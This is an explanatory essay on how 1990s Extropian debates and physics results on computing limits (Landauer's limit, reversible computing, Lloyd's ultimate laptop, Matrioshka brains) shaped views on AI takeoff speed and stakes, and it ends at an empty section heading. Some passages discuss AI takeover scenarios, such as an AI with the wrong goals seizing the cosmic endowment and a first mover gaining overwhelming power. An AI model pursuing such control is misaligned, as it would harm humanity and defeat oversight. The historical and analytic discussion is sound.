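# How 1990s transhumanist ideas about the physics of computation shaped assumptions about AI takeoff

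## Who were the transhumanists of the 1990s, and what is an AI takeoff?

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use science and technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing, death and the size of the brain. In the 1990s, one of its busiest forums was an email list run by a group who called themselves Extropians. They used it to argue about freezing the dead, private law, digital cash, space colonies, and what would happen once somebody built a machine smarter than a person. Several of them later wrote founding texts on the risks of AI.

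An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast, or hard, takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow, or soft, takeoff lasts years or decades. The length matters mostly because people can notice that a machine is going wrong and fix it if they have twenty years, but probably not if they have only a weekend.

### The Extropians

Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California and changed his surname from O'Connor, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 with another graduate student, T. O. Morrow. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy. They printed 50 copies of the first issue, according to *The Extropian Creed*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's portrait of the movement. An email list followed in 1991 and the Extropy Institute in 1992. At the first conference, in 1994, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote,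 on how robots would supersede people. Hughes (2002) reports in *The Politics of Transhumanism* that thousands of people subscribed to the list over its first decade, and that most Extropians had never met another one. In a poll from early 2002 that Hughes cites, more than 80% of Extropians were male, more than half were under thirty, and 56% called themselves libertarians or anarchists. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the *Observer*, introduced the Extropians to British readers as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult".

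In *A History of Transhumanism* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who took part in the discussions, named the regulars he had found more thoughtful than most: Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden; Alexander Chislenko; Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote about electronic cash for the magazine; and Robin Hanson, an economist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was trying to work out how to program a self-improving AI, was the most vocal proponent of a sudden and total transformation. Bostrom thought the quality of the postings "varied (putting it mildly)", but that the best were in some respects far ahead of anything in print. In 1998 he and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to give the subject a more academic and less cultish home.

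In 1986, before the Extropians had their own institution, the engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, which proposed using tiny machines to build products molecule by molecule. That same year, he and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute to prepare the world for this technology. Drexler spoke at the first Extropian conference and took part in the magazine's forums.

Much of what the Extropians took for granted can be inferred from what they read. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) recommends ten books as the quickest introduction to their worldview. They include *Engines of Creation*, Moravec's *Mind Children*, on the coming of intelligent robots, Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*, Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and a book by the economist Julian Simon against the idea that resources run out. The longer list adds Drexler's technical treatise *Nanosystems*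 and a novella by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The magazine covered much the same subjects. According to the index on the wiki Reboil, one 1993 issue contains J. Storrs Hall's article "Nanocomputers: 21st Century Hypercomputing", his review of *Nanosystems*, an essay by Moravec and Finney's piece on electronic cash. A subscriber would therefore have read about the physics of very small computers, the growth of computing power and molecular machinery together, often from the same few authors.

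By the end of the decade, some members wanted a list with a narrower focus. In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) announced a breakaway list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about, and reported repeated complaints that the parent list hardly discussed what to do now. SL4, a longer-lived offshoot, began with an email on 6 February 2000, according to *Timeline of the rationality community*. The name stood for "Shock Level Four", Yudkowsky's grade for the most startling ideas about future technology. A former subscriber recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the big topic on SL4 was artificial general intelligence. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that also worked on artificial general intelligence, followed in July.

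Subscribers had agreed to keep the early list private, and the public archive starts only in 1996, so outsiders cannot say with much confidence who first proposed what before then.

### Good's explosion and Vinge's singularity

The idea that machines might improve themselves beyond human reach is older than the Extropians. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traced it back through a 1949 lecture in which John von Neumann described machines building more complex machines in a process that "can become explosive", and through Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design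 better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same again, faster. The explosion depends mostly on this speedup, which Good's three steps don't establish. They show that the machine could build a better successor, but not how much better each generation would be or how long each would take. A chain of ever smaller or ever slower improvements would not explode. Good's argument also includes no physics. He did not say what such a machine would run on, or how far the improvement could go before it reached a limit.

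In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, networks that "wake up", close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge called the event a singularity because old models would stop working at that point and the future would become unpredictable. Others on the list used the word more literally, for a mathematical runaway in which computing power heads for infinity by a definite date. Vinge rejected that reading in 1998 because nothing in his version becomes infinite.

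The date came from projections of computer hardware. Computer speed is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, where one FLOP is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. At a workshop in 1992, Vinge reported, a minority of participants put the largest computers of the day within three orders of magnitude (a factor of a thousand) of the human brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computation than people generally assume, which could make the gap as wide as ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion). If computing power doubles every two years, the smaller gap closes in about 20 years and the larger in about 66. Most participants agreed with Moravec, who expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years.

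Vinge argued by analogy that progress would be rapid. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die, but people can simulate the test in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations faster still should speed up progress by a comparable amount, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The analogy is suggestive, but it extrapolates from a single earlier jump, and Vinge conceded in 1998 that his case for speed rested mostly on analogy with past progress.

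The 1993 paper also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks better. Many later arguments depend on this distinction. Vinge doubted that speed alone would turn the first into the second, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach a human insight after a thousand years of dog life.

In September 1998 Hanson organized a critical discussion of Vinge's singularity idea. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, Vinge replied, and members of the Extropians list then debated for two weeks. On 16 September Hanson passed on a message from Vinge, included in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), that described three possible futures: no singularity, a hard takeoff, or a soft takeoff. Vinge gave no durations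 there, though Hanson's own comment cites "about a century" as Vinge's figure for a soft takeoff, and in his 1993 paper Vinge had wondered what the world would be like a month or two, or a day or two, after the event.

Vinge then ranked his scenarios, though he called it foolish to bet. He thought the most likely was a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", in which intelligence arises from huge numbers of small networked processes rather than in one big machine. The second most likely was that no singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. The gradual amplification of human intelligence tied for third with "Metaman", a gentle merging of people and machines into something like a global organism.

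Vinge, whose name was associated with the singularity, ranked "very hard" first and "never" second, which is an odd basis for certainty. He even described how "never" might happen. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the usefulness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold gain in hardware adds the same small amount of usefulness. He suggested that analysts in a disappointing 2050 might find this obvious, but didn't assert that it was true.

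### Soon, fast and overwhelming

Three sets of ideas recur in these discussions. The first concerns the limits of computation, or how small, fast and efficient a computer could be under the laws of physics. The second is the exponential trend in computing power, which doubles every year or two. The third is nanotechnology in Drexler's sense, meaning machines that build things, including more machines, by placing molecules.

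People used these ideas to support three claims about AI: that it will come soon, that it will improve fast once it comes, and that it will be overwhelmingly powerful. A trend line extended to the capacity of the brain supports the first claim. High physical limits can't give a date, but they bear on the other two claims, since improvement can continue for longer before reaching those limits, and a mind on the hardware they allow might think enormously faster than its makers. Nanotechnology supported all three claims because it promised both the hardware and a quick way for a clever program to act on the physical world.

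The claims are independent. AI could arrive soon and then improve at the pace of ordinary industry, or arrive in 2200 and improve in a week. It could also improve in a week and still depend on human factories, power stations and money. Pressed during the debate to state his core idea, Vinge reduced it to two points: superhuman intelligence is plausible if progress continues for another few years, and progress after that would be harder to understand than progress in the past. Neither point specifies how fast a takeoff would be. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle," and said that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", while his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept and had not been defended. Hanson made the same complaint about Drexler, who had written at length on nanotechnology but had not, to Hanson's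 knowledge, publicly defended his private views on when it would come and how quickly things would then change.

### What the members disagreed about

The commentators argued surprisingly little about whether human-level AI was coming. Vinge remarked that outsiders usually doubted this step, whereas these critics mostly left it unchallenged and attacked his claim that the world after it would be unknowable. In *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), More had "no doubt" that human-level AI would arrive at some point, and the physicist Michael Nielsen assumed smarter-than-human machines within a few decades. Chislenko was an exception. He wrote that giving a simulated insect a million times the memory and speed results in "a lot of very fast insects". He also noticed that forecasters had been excited in turn by population, energy use and space travel, each time just before growth leveled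 off, and suspected that computer speed was next. Most list members evidently weren't persuaded. Hughes reports that in the 2002 poll, the average respondent expected the next event that would "radically reshape the future of humanity" to come in 2017, and only 21% expected no such event.

They disagreed much more about speed. Yudkowsky held that once a self-improving program took off, the whole process could last a fraction of a second, and that the program could start out far less capable than a human. More thought that the step from human-level to far greater intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, since humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't yet worked out how to raise it. He added that even a very fast thinker would have to wait for experiments, raise money and deal with slower people. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," More concluded. Hanson objected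 that the easy improvements come first and the later ones get harder. Damien Sullivan, another regular, pointed out that engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, so the feedback loop wasn't new. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" Sullivan asked. "I don't see why." In exponential growth the doubling time stays constant, while in explosive growth it keeps shrinking.

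Sandberg examined the claim of overwhelming power most carefully, asking what it would take for a technology to give its first owner unlimited power over everybody else. There would have to be no way to stop the technology or hide from it. The owner would have to be far enough ahead to detect and prevent every rival project, and willing to risk desperate counterattacks. Nuclear weapons had not met these conditions, and Sandberg expected that superintelligence and nanotechnology would not either, because neither would appear without years of prototypes and competitors. Bostrom saw fewer obstacles. He expected either technology to lead fairly soon to the other, and thought superintelligence alone might change the world in a very short time. But he also said that without nanotechnology, probably nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days.

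Yudkowsky, who was at one extreme on most of these questions, parodied the disagreements in a mock-biblical chapter posted to the list. In it, each member sees the singularity in terms of his own field, "as if he himself had invented it". Vinge, a mathematician, sees models break down. Hanson, an economist, sees another revolution whose pace can be known. Drexler, who works in nanoseconds and picoseconds, speaks of high-speed intelligence.

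On the same day, Yudkowsky gave a serious explanation of his own confidence. With as much computing power as a brain and a Manhattan Project to help, he thought he could have a superhuman mind running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. The one-hour estimate depended on fast infrastructure, which he said he understood only as a good amateur. "I am assured of the existence of fast infrastructures by Dr. Drexler," Yudkowsky wrote, and he offered to assure Drexler in return that such computers could be programmed, if Drexler ever worried about it.

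## What does physics say about the most a computer could do?

Yudkowsky accepted the existence of fast infrastructure on Drexler's word, but the idea that computers could become enormously better had some support in published physics. From the 1960s on, physicists worked out limits that apply to any computer, whatever its parts, on the heat it must give off, the number of operations it can perform each second, and the amount of information it can hold. The gap between a system's current performance and these physical limits is its headroom, and some Extropians spent a good deal of time considering what someone could do with it.

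### Heat, and how to avoid it

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer asked whether computing must produce a minimum amount of heat. He imagined a particle that can sit in either of two valleys separated by a hill, where the left-hand valley stands for 0 and the right-hand valley for 1. Suppose an engineer wants the particle to end up in the right-hand valley wherever it began. If the engineer knows where it began, this takes no net energy. A particle on the right can stay there. A particle on the left needs a push over the hill, but the engineer can recover the energy by braking it on the way down.

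A computer, however, applies the same push whatever the data. Without friction, no single push can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting points, because the laws of mechanics work equally well backward. In reverse, a particle at rest on the right would have to end up in two different places, which is impossible. Friction makes the operation easy but produces heat.

Landauer called an operation logically irreversible if its output doesn't determine its inputs. Erasing a bit is irreversible, and so is AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, since an output of 0 could have come from three pairs of inputs. A computer must give off at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit it loses this way, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a computer running on one watt can erase at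 most about 3 × 10^20 bits per second, though a colder one can erase more. *Landauer's Principle* (2016), an entry in an online notebook, describes the result as "somewhat disputed", but it's the standard starting point for estimates of what future computers could do.

The limit applies only to erasing information. John von Neumann had wrongly suggested in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate at least this much energy. Landauer did think that useful computers could not avoid erasing. He reasoned that a machine could save all its intermediate results instead, but they would fill its memory, and clearing that memory for the next program would require the erasures it had avoided.

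*Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) describes a machine that avoids the Landauer limit by never erasing information. The machine runs a program and records every step, then copies the answer onto blank tape, which destroys no information. Finally, it runs the program backward, using the record to undo each step, until the record is blank again and only the original input and the copied answer remain. The method takes about twice as many steps as ordinary computing and can need a lot of temporary memory. Bennett showed that splitting a long job into segments reduces the memory needed but doubles the time again.

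Reversible computing means computing without erasing information, and its main drawback is that saving energy makes it slow. Bennett described a chemical computer in which random thermal motion carries out each step, with a slight push forward. As long as the push is weaker than kT, the computer's speed is proportional to the energy it uses per step. Halving the speed halves the heat per step and cuts the heat per second to a quarter. Such a machine could use arbitrarily little energy per step if it ran slowly enough.

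The enzyme that copies DNA into RNA can run in either direction, and Bennett used it as his example from nature. Cells still use roughly 5 to 50 kT of energy on each step of their genetic machinery. Bennett presumed that they use it for speed, to stay ahead of radiation damage, unwanted reactions and competitors. Landauer accepted the correction, and in 1991 he wrote in *Information is Physical*, an article in *Physics Today*, that no step in a computer has an unavoidable energy requirement.

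### Limits on speed and memory

A physical system computes by moving from one state to another that is clearly distinguishable from it. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that each change takes a minimum time that depends on the system's energy. A system whose average energy is E above its lowest possible energy needs at least πħ/(2E) seconds, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^-34 joule seconds. It can therefore make at most 2E/(πħ) changes per second, or about 6 × 10^33 per joule. Margolus and Levitin gave a figure of about 3 × 10^33, because a system that passes through a long series of different states can change state at only half the maximum rate of one that alternates between two.

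*The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) shows that certain quantum states with just two energy levels reach this bound exactly, so no proof could lower it for every system.

The bound applies to the total number of operations, however they are divided among a computer's logic gates, the basic components that perform them. Dividing the same energy among a thousand gates instead of one makes each gate run at a thousandth of the speed, so the total stays the same. The total therefore doesn't determine serial speed, which is how fast a computer completes steps that must follow one another. A trillion slow processors and one very fast processor could have the same total, but only the fast one would get through a long chain of reasoning quickly.

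The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius R containing total energy E can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter inside a radius of five centimetres, this comes to about 10^42 bits. Only black holes are known to reach this limit, which is far above what ordinary objects can store. Ćirković and Radujkov, in *On the Maximal Quantity of Processed Information in the Physical Eschatological Context*, preferred an even higher limit that grows with the region's surface area, because they thought gravity itself might store information.

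### A one-kilogram computer

The best-known application of these results is the "ultimate laptop", which the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd described in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (*Nature*, 2000). It is a hypothetical computer that weighs one kilogram, fills one litre and runs at the limits of physics. By E = mc², a kilogram contains about 9 × 10^16 joules. At 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule, the laptop could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

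Lloyd estimated the laptop's memory by counting the states available to a litre of radiation with that much energy. The result was about 2 × 10^31 bits, roughly eleven orders of magnitude below Bekenstein's bound. With all its memory in use, the laptop could flip each bit about 10^19 times per second, or about 10^10 times while a signal crossed the machine at the speed of light. Most of the computation would therefore have to happen in parallel, without waiting for signals from other parts of the machine.

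A smaller computer would be better at serial work. Lloyd considered the extreme case, in which the kilogram is compressed into a black hole about 10^-27 metres in radius. A signal could travel around it in about the time it takes to flip a bit. The black hole would have far less memory, about 10^16 bits, and would evaporate after roughly 10^-19 seconds. Lloyd said that knowing whether it could be programmed, even in principle, would require a theory of quantum gravity, which nobody had.

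Lloyd was clear that 5 × 10^50 is a bound, not a design. Reaching it would require using all the energy in the kilogram for computing, but in a real computer nearly all of that energy stays in the mass of the particles. To free it, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compared its memory to "a thermonuclear explosion or a little piece of the Big Bang". Running a program would then require precise control of this explosion.

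Correcting errors would be just as hard. Even if the laptop made only one mistake in ten billion operations, correcting them would take about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the entire output of the Sun, passing through a one-litre box. Lloyd concluded that the machine would have to run below its maximum speed.

He also worked out a less extreme version, in which the kilogram remains ordinary matter. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each one stored a bit, and electrical forces flipped each bit 10^15 times per second, the total would be about 10^40 operations per second. This isn't a design either. Reading out a memory of 10^23 bits in sequence, at a trillion bits per second, would take thousands of years. Heat is a worse problem. If every operation erased one bit at room temperature, the kilogram would give off 3 × 10^19 watts, more than a hundred times the sunlight that reaches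 the Earth. Such a computer could exist only if almost all its operations were reversible, and reversible machines save energy by running slowly.

Lloyd put the gap between an ordinary laptop of his time and the ultimate one at forty orders of magnitude. He noted that computers would close the gap in about 250 years if they kept doubling in power every two years, but called that extrapolation "highly unlikely", since Moore's law is "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". Lloyd later estimated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits in its history, not counting any information stored in gravity.

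### Jupiter brains and Matrioshka brains

The Extropians were thinking about enormous computers before Lloyd's paper appeared. They drew on work by Landauer, Bennett and Bekenstein, and on Drexler's designs for computers with molecular parts. In the early 1990s, people on their mailing list began to talk about "Jupiter brains", computers the size of planets that might house one gigantic mind or a whole society of minds in software.

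The most careful treatment was Sandberg's *The physics of information processing superobjects* (1999), subtitled "Daily Life Among the Jupiter Brains", which was largely about what such brains could not do. Sandberg begins the abstract with "Physics limits information processing" and promises to sketch the constraints that density, speed, size, heat and communication impose. Hanson (1999) forwarded the abstract to the list in *New Article at Journal of Transhumanism*.

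Sandberg's largest example of a solid computer, "Zeus", is a 9,000 km sphere of diamondoid, a diamond-like material that engineers would build atom by atom. It uses reversible circuits and draws power from fusion reactors outside a surrounding shield. The shield protects the sphere from radiation and carries the radiators that shed its heat. Only the outer 1.35 km is used for computing and memory. The rest, more than 99.9% of the volume, consists of optical links between parts of the surface. Sandberg called this the cortex model, after the thin outer layer of the human brain.

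A rough calculation shows why so much of the sphere is wiring. If each processor needs a fixed number of links about as long as the sphere's radius, the total volume of the links grows with the number of processors times the radius. The sphere's volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the number of processors that fit can grow only with the square. The processors therefore fill a layer of about the same thickness however big the sphere is, and the links fill the space beneath it. Sandberg had already limited the wiring by assuming a network in which only 1% of the links were long and messages took several hops.

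In a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, Sandberg considered signal delay and heat separately. If all parts of a computer have to stay synchronised, it can't be much wider than the distance light travels in one cycle. A computer with a cycle of a billionth of a second can be only centimetres across. One the size of the Earth could manage about 25 cycles per second, which is slower than a neuron can fire. Bigger machines are possible, but they have to work as a hierarchy of small, fast parts that exchange messages more slowly, as computers on the internet do.

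Heat limits a computer's size because a spherical computer produces heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface. If it gives off P watts per cubic metre and its surface is at temperature T, its radius can be at most 3σT⁴/P, where σ is the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat. Sandberg took 3,600 kelvin as the highest temperature any molecular material could withstand. The radius could then be at most 29 cm at roughly the power density of a modern processor, or 2 km at that of a human brain.

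A computer made of reversible circuits can be much larger if it runs more slowly. In Sandberg's example, a sphere of these circuits can be 470 metres in radius at full speed, but 470 km at 3% of full speed, because each cubic metre then gives off a thousandth of the heat. The larger sphere has a billion times the volume, so even at the lower speed it does about thirty million times as much computing in total. Pumping coolant through the interior would also allow a larger sphere, but would take up space and lengthen delays. Sandberg concluded that "building a Jupiter-sized computer is tough", and that a planet-sized one would have to be either reversible or mostly storage.

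This matters for takeoff because people often treat the room for improvement in computers as a single quantity. In Sandberg's example, a designer gains an enormous amount of total computing but loses serial speed. A civilization that wanted the most thought in total would build something large, cold and slow, but a machine that had to out-think its makers within days would be better off small and hot.

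Robert Bradbury, another list member, thought Jupiter brains were already out of date. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) pointed out that an object the size of Jupiter would melt if it used all the power of a star, and would waste much of the power it did use on pumping coolant. He proposed a set of nested shells around the star, each made of a vast number of orbiting computers. The innermost shell would run on starlight, and each shell further out would run on the waste heat of the one inside it. Bradbury thought this might use 80 to 90% of the star's energy, compared with about 30% for a single shell. He named the design the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls, and estimated its capacity at 10^15 to 10^16 times that of all human minds together.

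The shells would consist of "computronium", which Darling's *Matrioshka brain* defines as material engineered at the atomic scale to process information. Bradbury expected each shell to need a different material, since one that computes well near a star might work badly in the cold farther out.

That December Wei Dai, a programmer on the list, objected to the design's putting energy collection, computing and erasure in the same place. Dai thought it would be better to compute reversibly in one supercooled sphere and send the unwanted bits elsewhere for erasure, perhaps near a black hole. Bradbury (1999), in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, found the black-hole suggestion "*very* interesting" but rejected the sphere, because cooling anything below the temperature of empty space takes a lot of energy, and cold computers need huge radiators, which push the parts further apart.

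Bradbury then quoted *Nanosystems*, in which Drexler estimated that a cubic metre packed with his mechanical computers would produce about 10^12 watts of heat, which "exceeds any possible means of cooling". Bradbury took this to mean that a cubic metre of computronium could not run for very long. In *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, written the same week, Bradbury (1999) told an admirer that the paper behind the idea was "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation, and agreed that making such a brain larger brings diminishing returns.

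### Is there a ceiling?

Yudkowsky was less willing to accept limits. In June 1999, he responded to a news article by writing "So much for the black-hole limits on Jupiter Brains" in *TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains* (Yudkowsky, 1999). The Tardis, the time machine in the television series *Doctor Who*, is bigger on the inside than on the outside. Yudkowsky imagined folding many Jupiter brains into pockets with the same property and linking them into a larger brain, then perhaps folding up that one too. He admitted that he didn't know whether physics would permit the second step, and he was partly offering an idea for a science-fiction story.

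Yudkowsky also gave a serious argument in the message for his view that "I don't think there *is* a ceiling." He thought that mere humans kept discovering, every few years, that physics allows hundreds or thousands of times more than they had believed, so minds far beyond ours would surely never reach a final limit.

Physicists have been wrong about the limits of computation before. Landauer (1994), in *Zig Zag Path to Understanding*, looked back on the study of ultimate limits and wrote that "all of the first answers have been misleading". Physicists had assumed that every logical step required a minimum energy, for example, and more careful reasoning about the same physics showed that it didn't. The minimum energy for erasing a bit survived that correction, and Margolus and Levitin's bound is a theorem of quantum mechanics that real systems can reach. A new theory of gravity might change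 the limits for black holes. Still, past mistakes about several limits are weak evidence that there are none.

Yudkowsky didn't need the claim. If the physical limit is dozens of orders of magnitude away, a self-improving AI could improve enormously before reaching it, and whether that takes a week or a thousand years depends on other things. Signal delay and heat, the constraints that Sandberg and Bradbury worried about, apply much earlier and already matter in a computer a few centimetres across.

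### From limits to stakes

Ćirković and Radujkov used the Landauer limit to estimate how much information an advanced civilization could ever process, rather than how fast it could compute. They cited Sandberg's paper and thanked Bostrom for motivating their study. Their estimate assumed that the civilization's computers ran at 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of empty space, and used kT ln 2 of energy for every step. A civilization that could turn the whole mass of one planetary system like ours into usable energy could then process about 7 × 10^69 bits. They considered this figure conservative because it ignored reversible computing.

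In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used this kind of estimate in an argument about ethics. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. For each star he assumed a computer that performs 10^42 operations per second, citing the 2002 version of Bradbury's manuscript on Matrioshka brains and Drexler's *Nanosystems*. That gives a total of 10^55 operations per second. Bostrom put the human brain at 10^17 operations per second or less, so these computers could run about 10^38 human minds at once. Each century of delay in colonizing the supercluster would therefore lose about 10^38 potential lives, or about 10^29 every second.

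Bostrom called the estimate conservative because it relied only on mechanisms that somebody had at least outlined in the literature. It is also conservative compared with the physical limit. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough to erase about 10^47 bits per second at room temperature. If each operation erases one bit, that is a hundred thousand times the power needed for 10^42 operations per second. The engineering is much less secure, because the man who wrote the outline had recently called it a collection of notes.

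Bostrom's conclusion can hold despite that weakness. He repeated the calculation for ordinary biological people, with ten billion around each star, and still found a loss of more than 10^13 potential lives per second. "What matters for present purposes is not the exact numbers", he wrote, "but the fact that they are huge."

Bostrom argued for putting safety ahead of speed, because whether colonization ever happens matters far more than when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people can cause will last for years or decades. For someone who wants to maximize the total number of good lives, cutting the risk of extinction or permanent collapse by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would have to balance safety against speed, since those people might die before the benefits arrived.

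The computing power of a star doesn't affect this comparison. Doubling the number of lives each star can support doubles both the loss from delay and the loss from extinction, so their ratio stays the same. The figure of ten million years comes from the lifespan of galaxies. The physical limits matter when somebody weighs the far future against a present good, such as curing a disease, because they make the future's potential value so large. According to *Astronomical waste*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, later writers have mostly used Bostrom's phrase for the loss from extinction or a flawed future rather than the loss from delay.

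In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the resources within humanity's reach its "cosmic endowment" and used them to show how much people could lose if an AI with the wrong goals took control. The size of the endowment is practically the same whether that AI arrives in 2030 or 2300, and whether it takes an afternoon or a century to surpass human abilities.

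## How far below the physical limits are brains and chips?

Lloyd's forty orders of magnitude are the gap between an ordinary laptop and a computer that would amount to a controlled thermonuclear explosion, so they are little help to chip designers. The Landauer limit is a more practical ceiling, because nearly all computers erase information as they work. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, compared AI chips with this limit in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill. The three also estimated how much further AI could go with better software and more factories, and warned that the paper was "a rough research note".

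### Ten bits per operation

At the Landauer limit, one joule is enough to erase about 3 × 10^20 bits at room temperature. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimated that a chip must erase about ten bits per FLOP. They assumed that each FLOP combines two 8-bit numbers into one, which loses eight bits, then allowed a little more for intermediate steps and rounded the total to ten. This gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Chips in March 2025 could manage about 10^13, which is below the limit by a factor of three million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

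The number of erasures per joule comes from physics, but the figure of ten erasures per multiplication is a judgement, and probably an optimistic one. A standard circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers forms 64 one-bit products and adds them up in columns, and it overwrites these intermediate bits the next time it runs. If that comes to a few hundred erasures per multiplication, the headroom shrinks to about five orders of magnitude. A circuit could get down to ten only by undoing its intermediate steps, as in Bennett's method, which would make it a partly reversible computer. The calculation also covers only energy, and a chip that reached the limit might be very slow or very expensive.

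Chips of the present kind will not come close to the physical limit. Forethought cites an estimate by Epoch, an institute that tracks trends in AI, that these chips have room for a 200-fold improvement, or a little over two orders of magnitude. This is an engineering forecast, so an invention could prove it wrong without breaking any law of physics.

### Sunlight and software

People could also build more chips. Forethought estimates that data centres use 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and that AI accounts for 10 to 20% of this, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. Davidson and his colleagues thought AI's share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000 times. Together, these changes would increase the energy available to AI about 300,000 times, or roughly five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's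 output in space would add about nine more.

The Sun's output is known from physics, but the fraction that anyone would collect and use for chips is a guess. The world uses roughly 2 × 10^13 watts, so 3,000 times as much would be about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

The software estimate is the largest and has the least to do with physics. Davidson and his colleagues estimated that a person's brain does 10^24 FLOP of computing in a lifetime of learning. They guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6, which did not exist yet, would take 10^29 FLOP, by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of the model's computations was as useful as one of the brain's, the person would have learned with 100,000 times less computing, so software should have at least five orders of magnitude left to gain.

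They also thought a better learner than the brain was possible. People spend only a small part of their time studying, their teaching materials could be better, and the brain evolved through blind search and had to be made of living cells. Davidson and a colleague had earlier estimated that these factors add another four to ten orders of magnitude. The total is nine to fifteen, and Forethought uses the midpoint, twelve.

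If the figure for human learning is right, the brain is decent evidence for the first five of the twelve orders of magnitude from software. The other seven are an opinion about how good a learner could be. The starting point is also odd, because a guess that GPT-6 would use ten times as much computing would have raised the estimated headroom by an order of magnitude without changing what software can do. Adding six orders from chips and five from factories to the twelve from software makes 23, or 32 with all the Sun's energy. The software estimate, which isn't based on a physical limit, accounts for more than half of the 23.

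A ceiling on software would have to be a proof that no program can do some job in fewer steps. Such proofs are rare, but in 2026 OpenAI claimed one for matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of an AI system's computing. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the way schools teach takes about n^3 operations. Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and decades of further work lowered the exponent to 2.371339, according to Alman and Li (2026). The only known lower bound was 2, because a program has to read and write n^2 numbers, and many researchers conjectured that 2 was the answer. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method that takes about n^2.25 operations for very large tables, and outside researchers have since proved the result again. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, by Andreas Maier, reports that OpenAI released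 an AI-generated proof of the matching lower bound in November. The paper also states the exponent in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If the lower-bound proof is correct, the exponent is exactly 9/4, and no method can have a lower one.

This hardly matters in practice. The exponent describes how the work grows with the size of the tables, and a method with a low exponent can involve so much extra work that it is faster only on tables far larger than anyone uses. Weinstein (2026) wrote in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that the theoretically faster methods known by May still struggled to beat conventional ones in everyday computing. Even without the extra work, lowering the exponent from 2.371 to 2.25 would make multiplying tables with 10,000 rows only about three times faster. The theorem also doesn't limit learning, because a better training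 method might need fewer or smaller multiplications, or only approximate answers.

### The dispute over the brain

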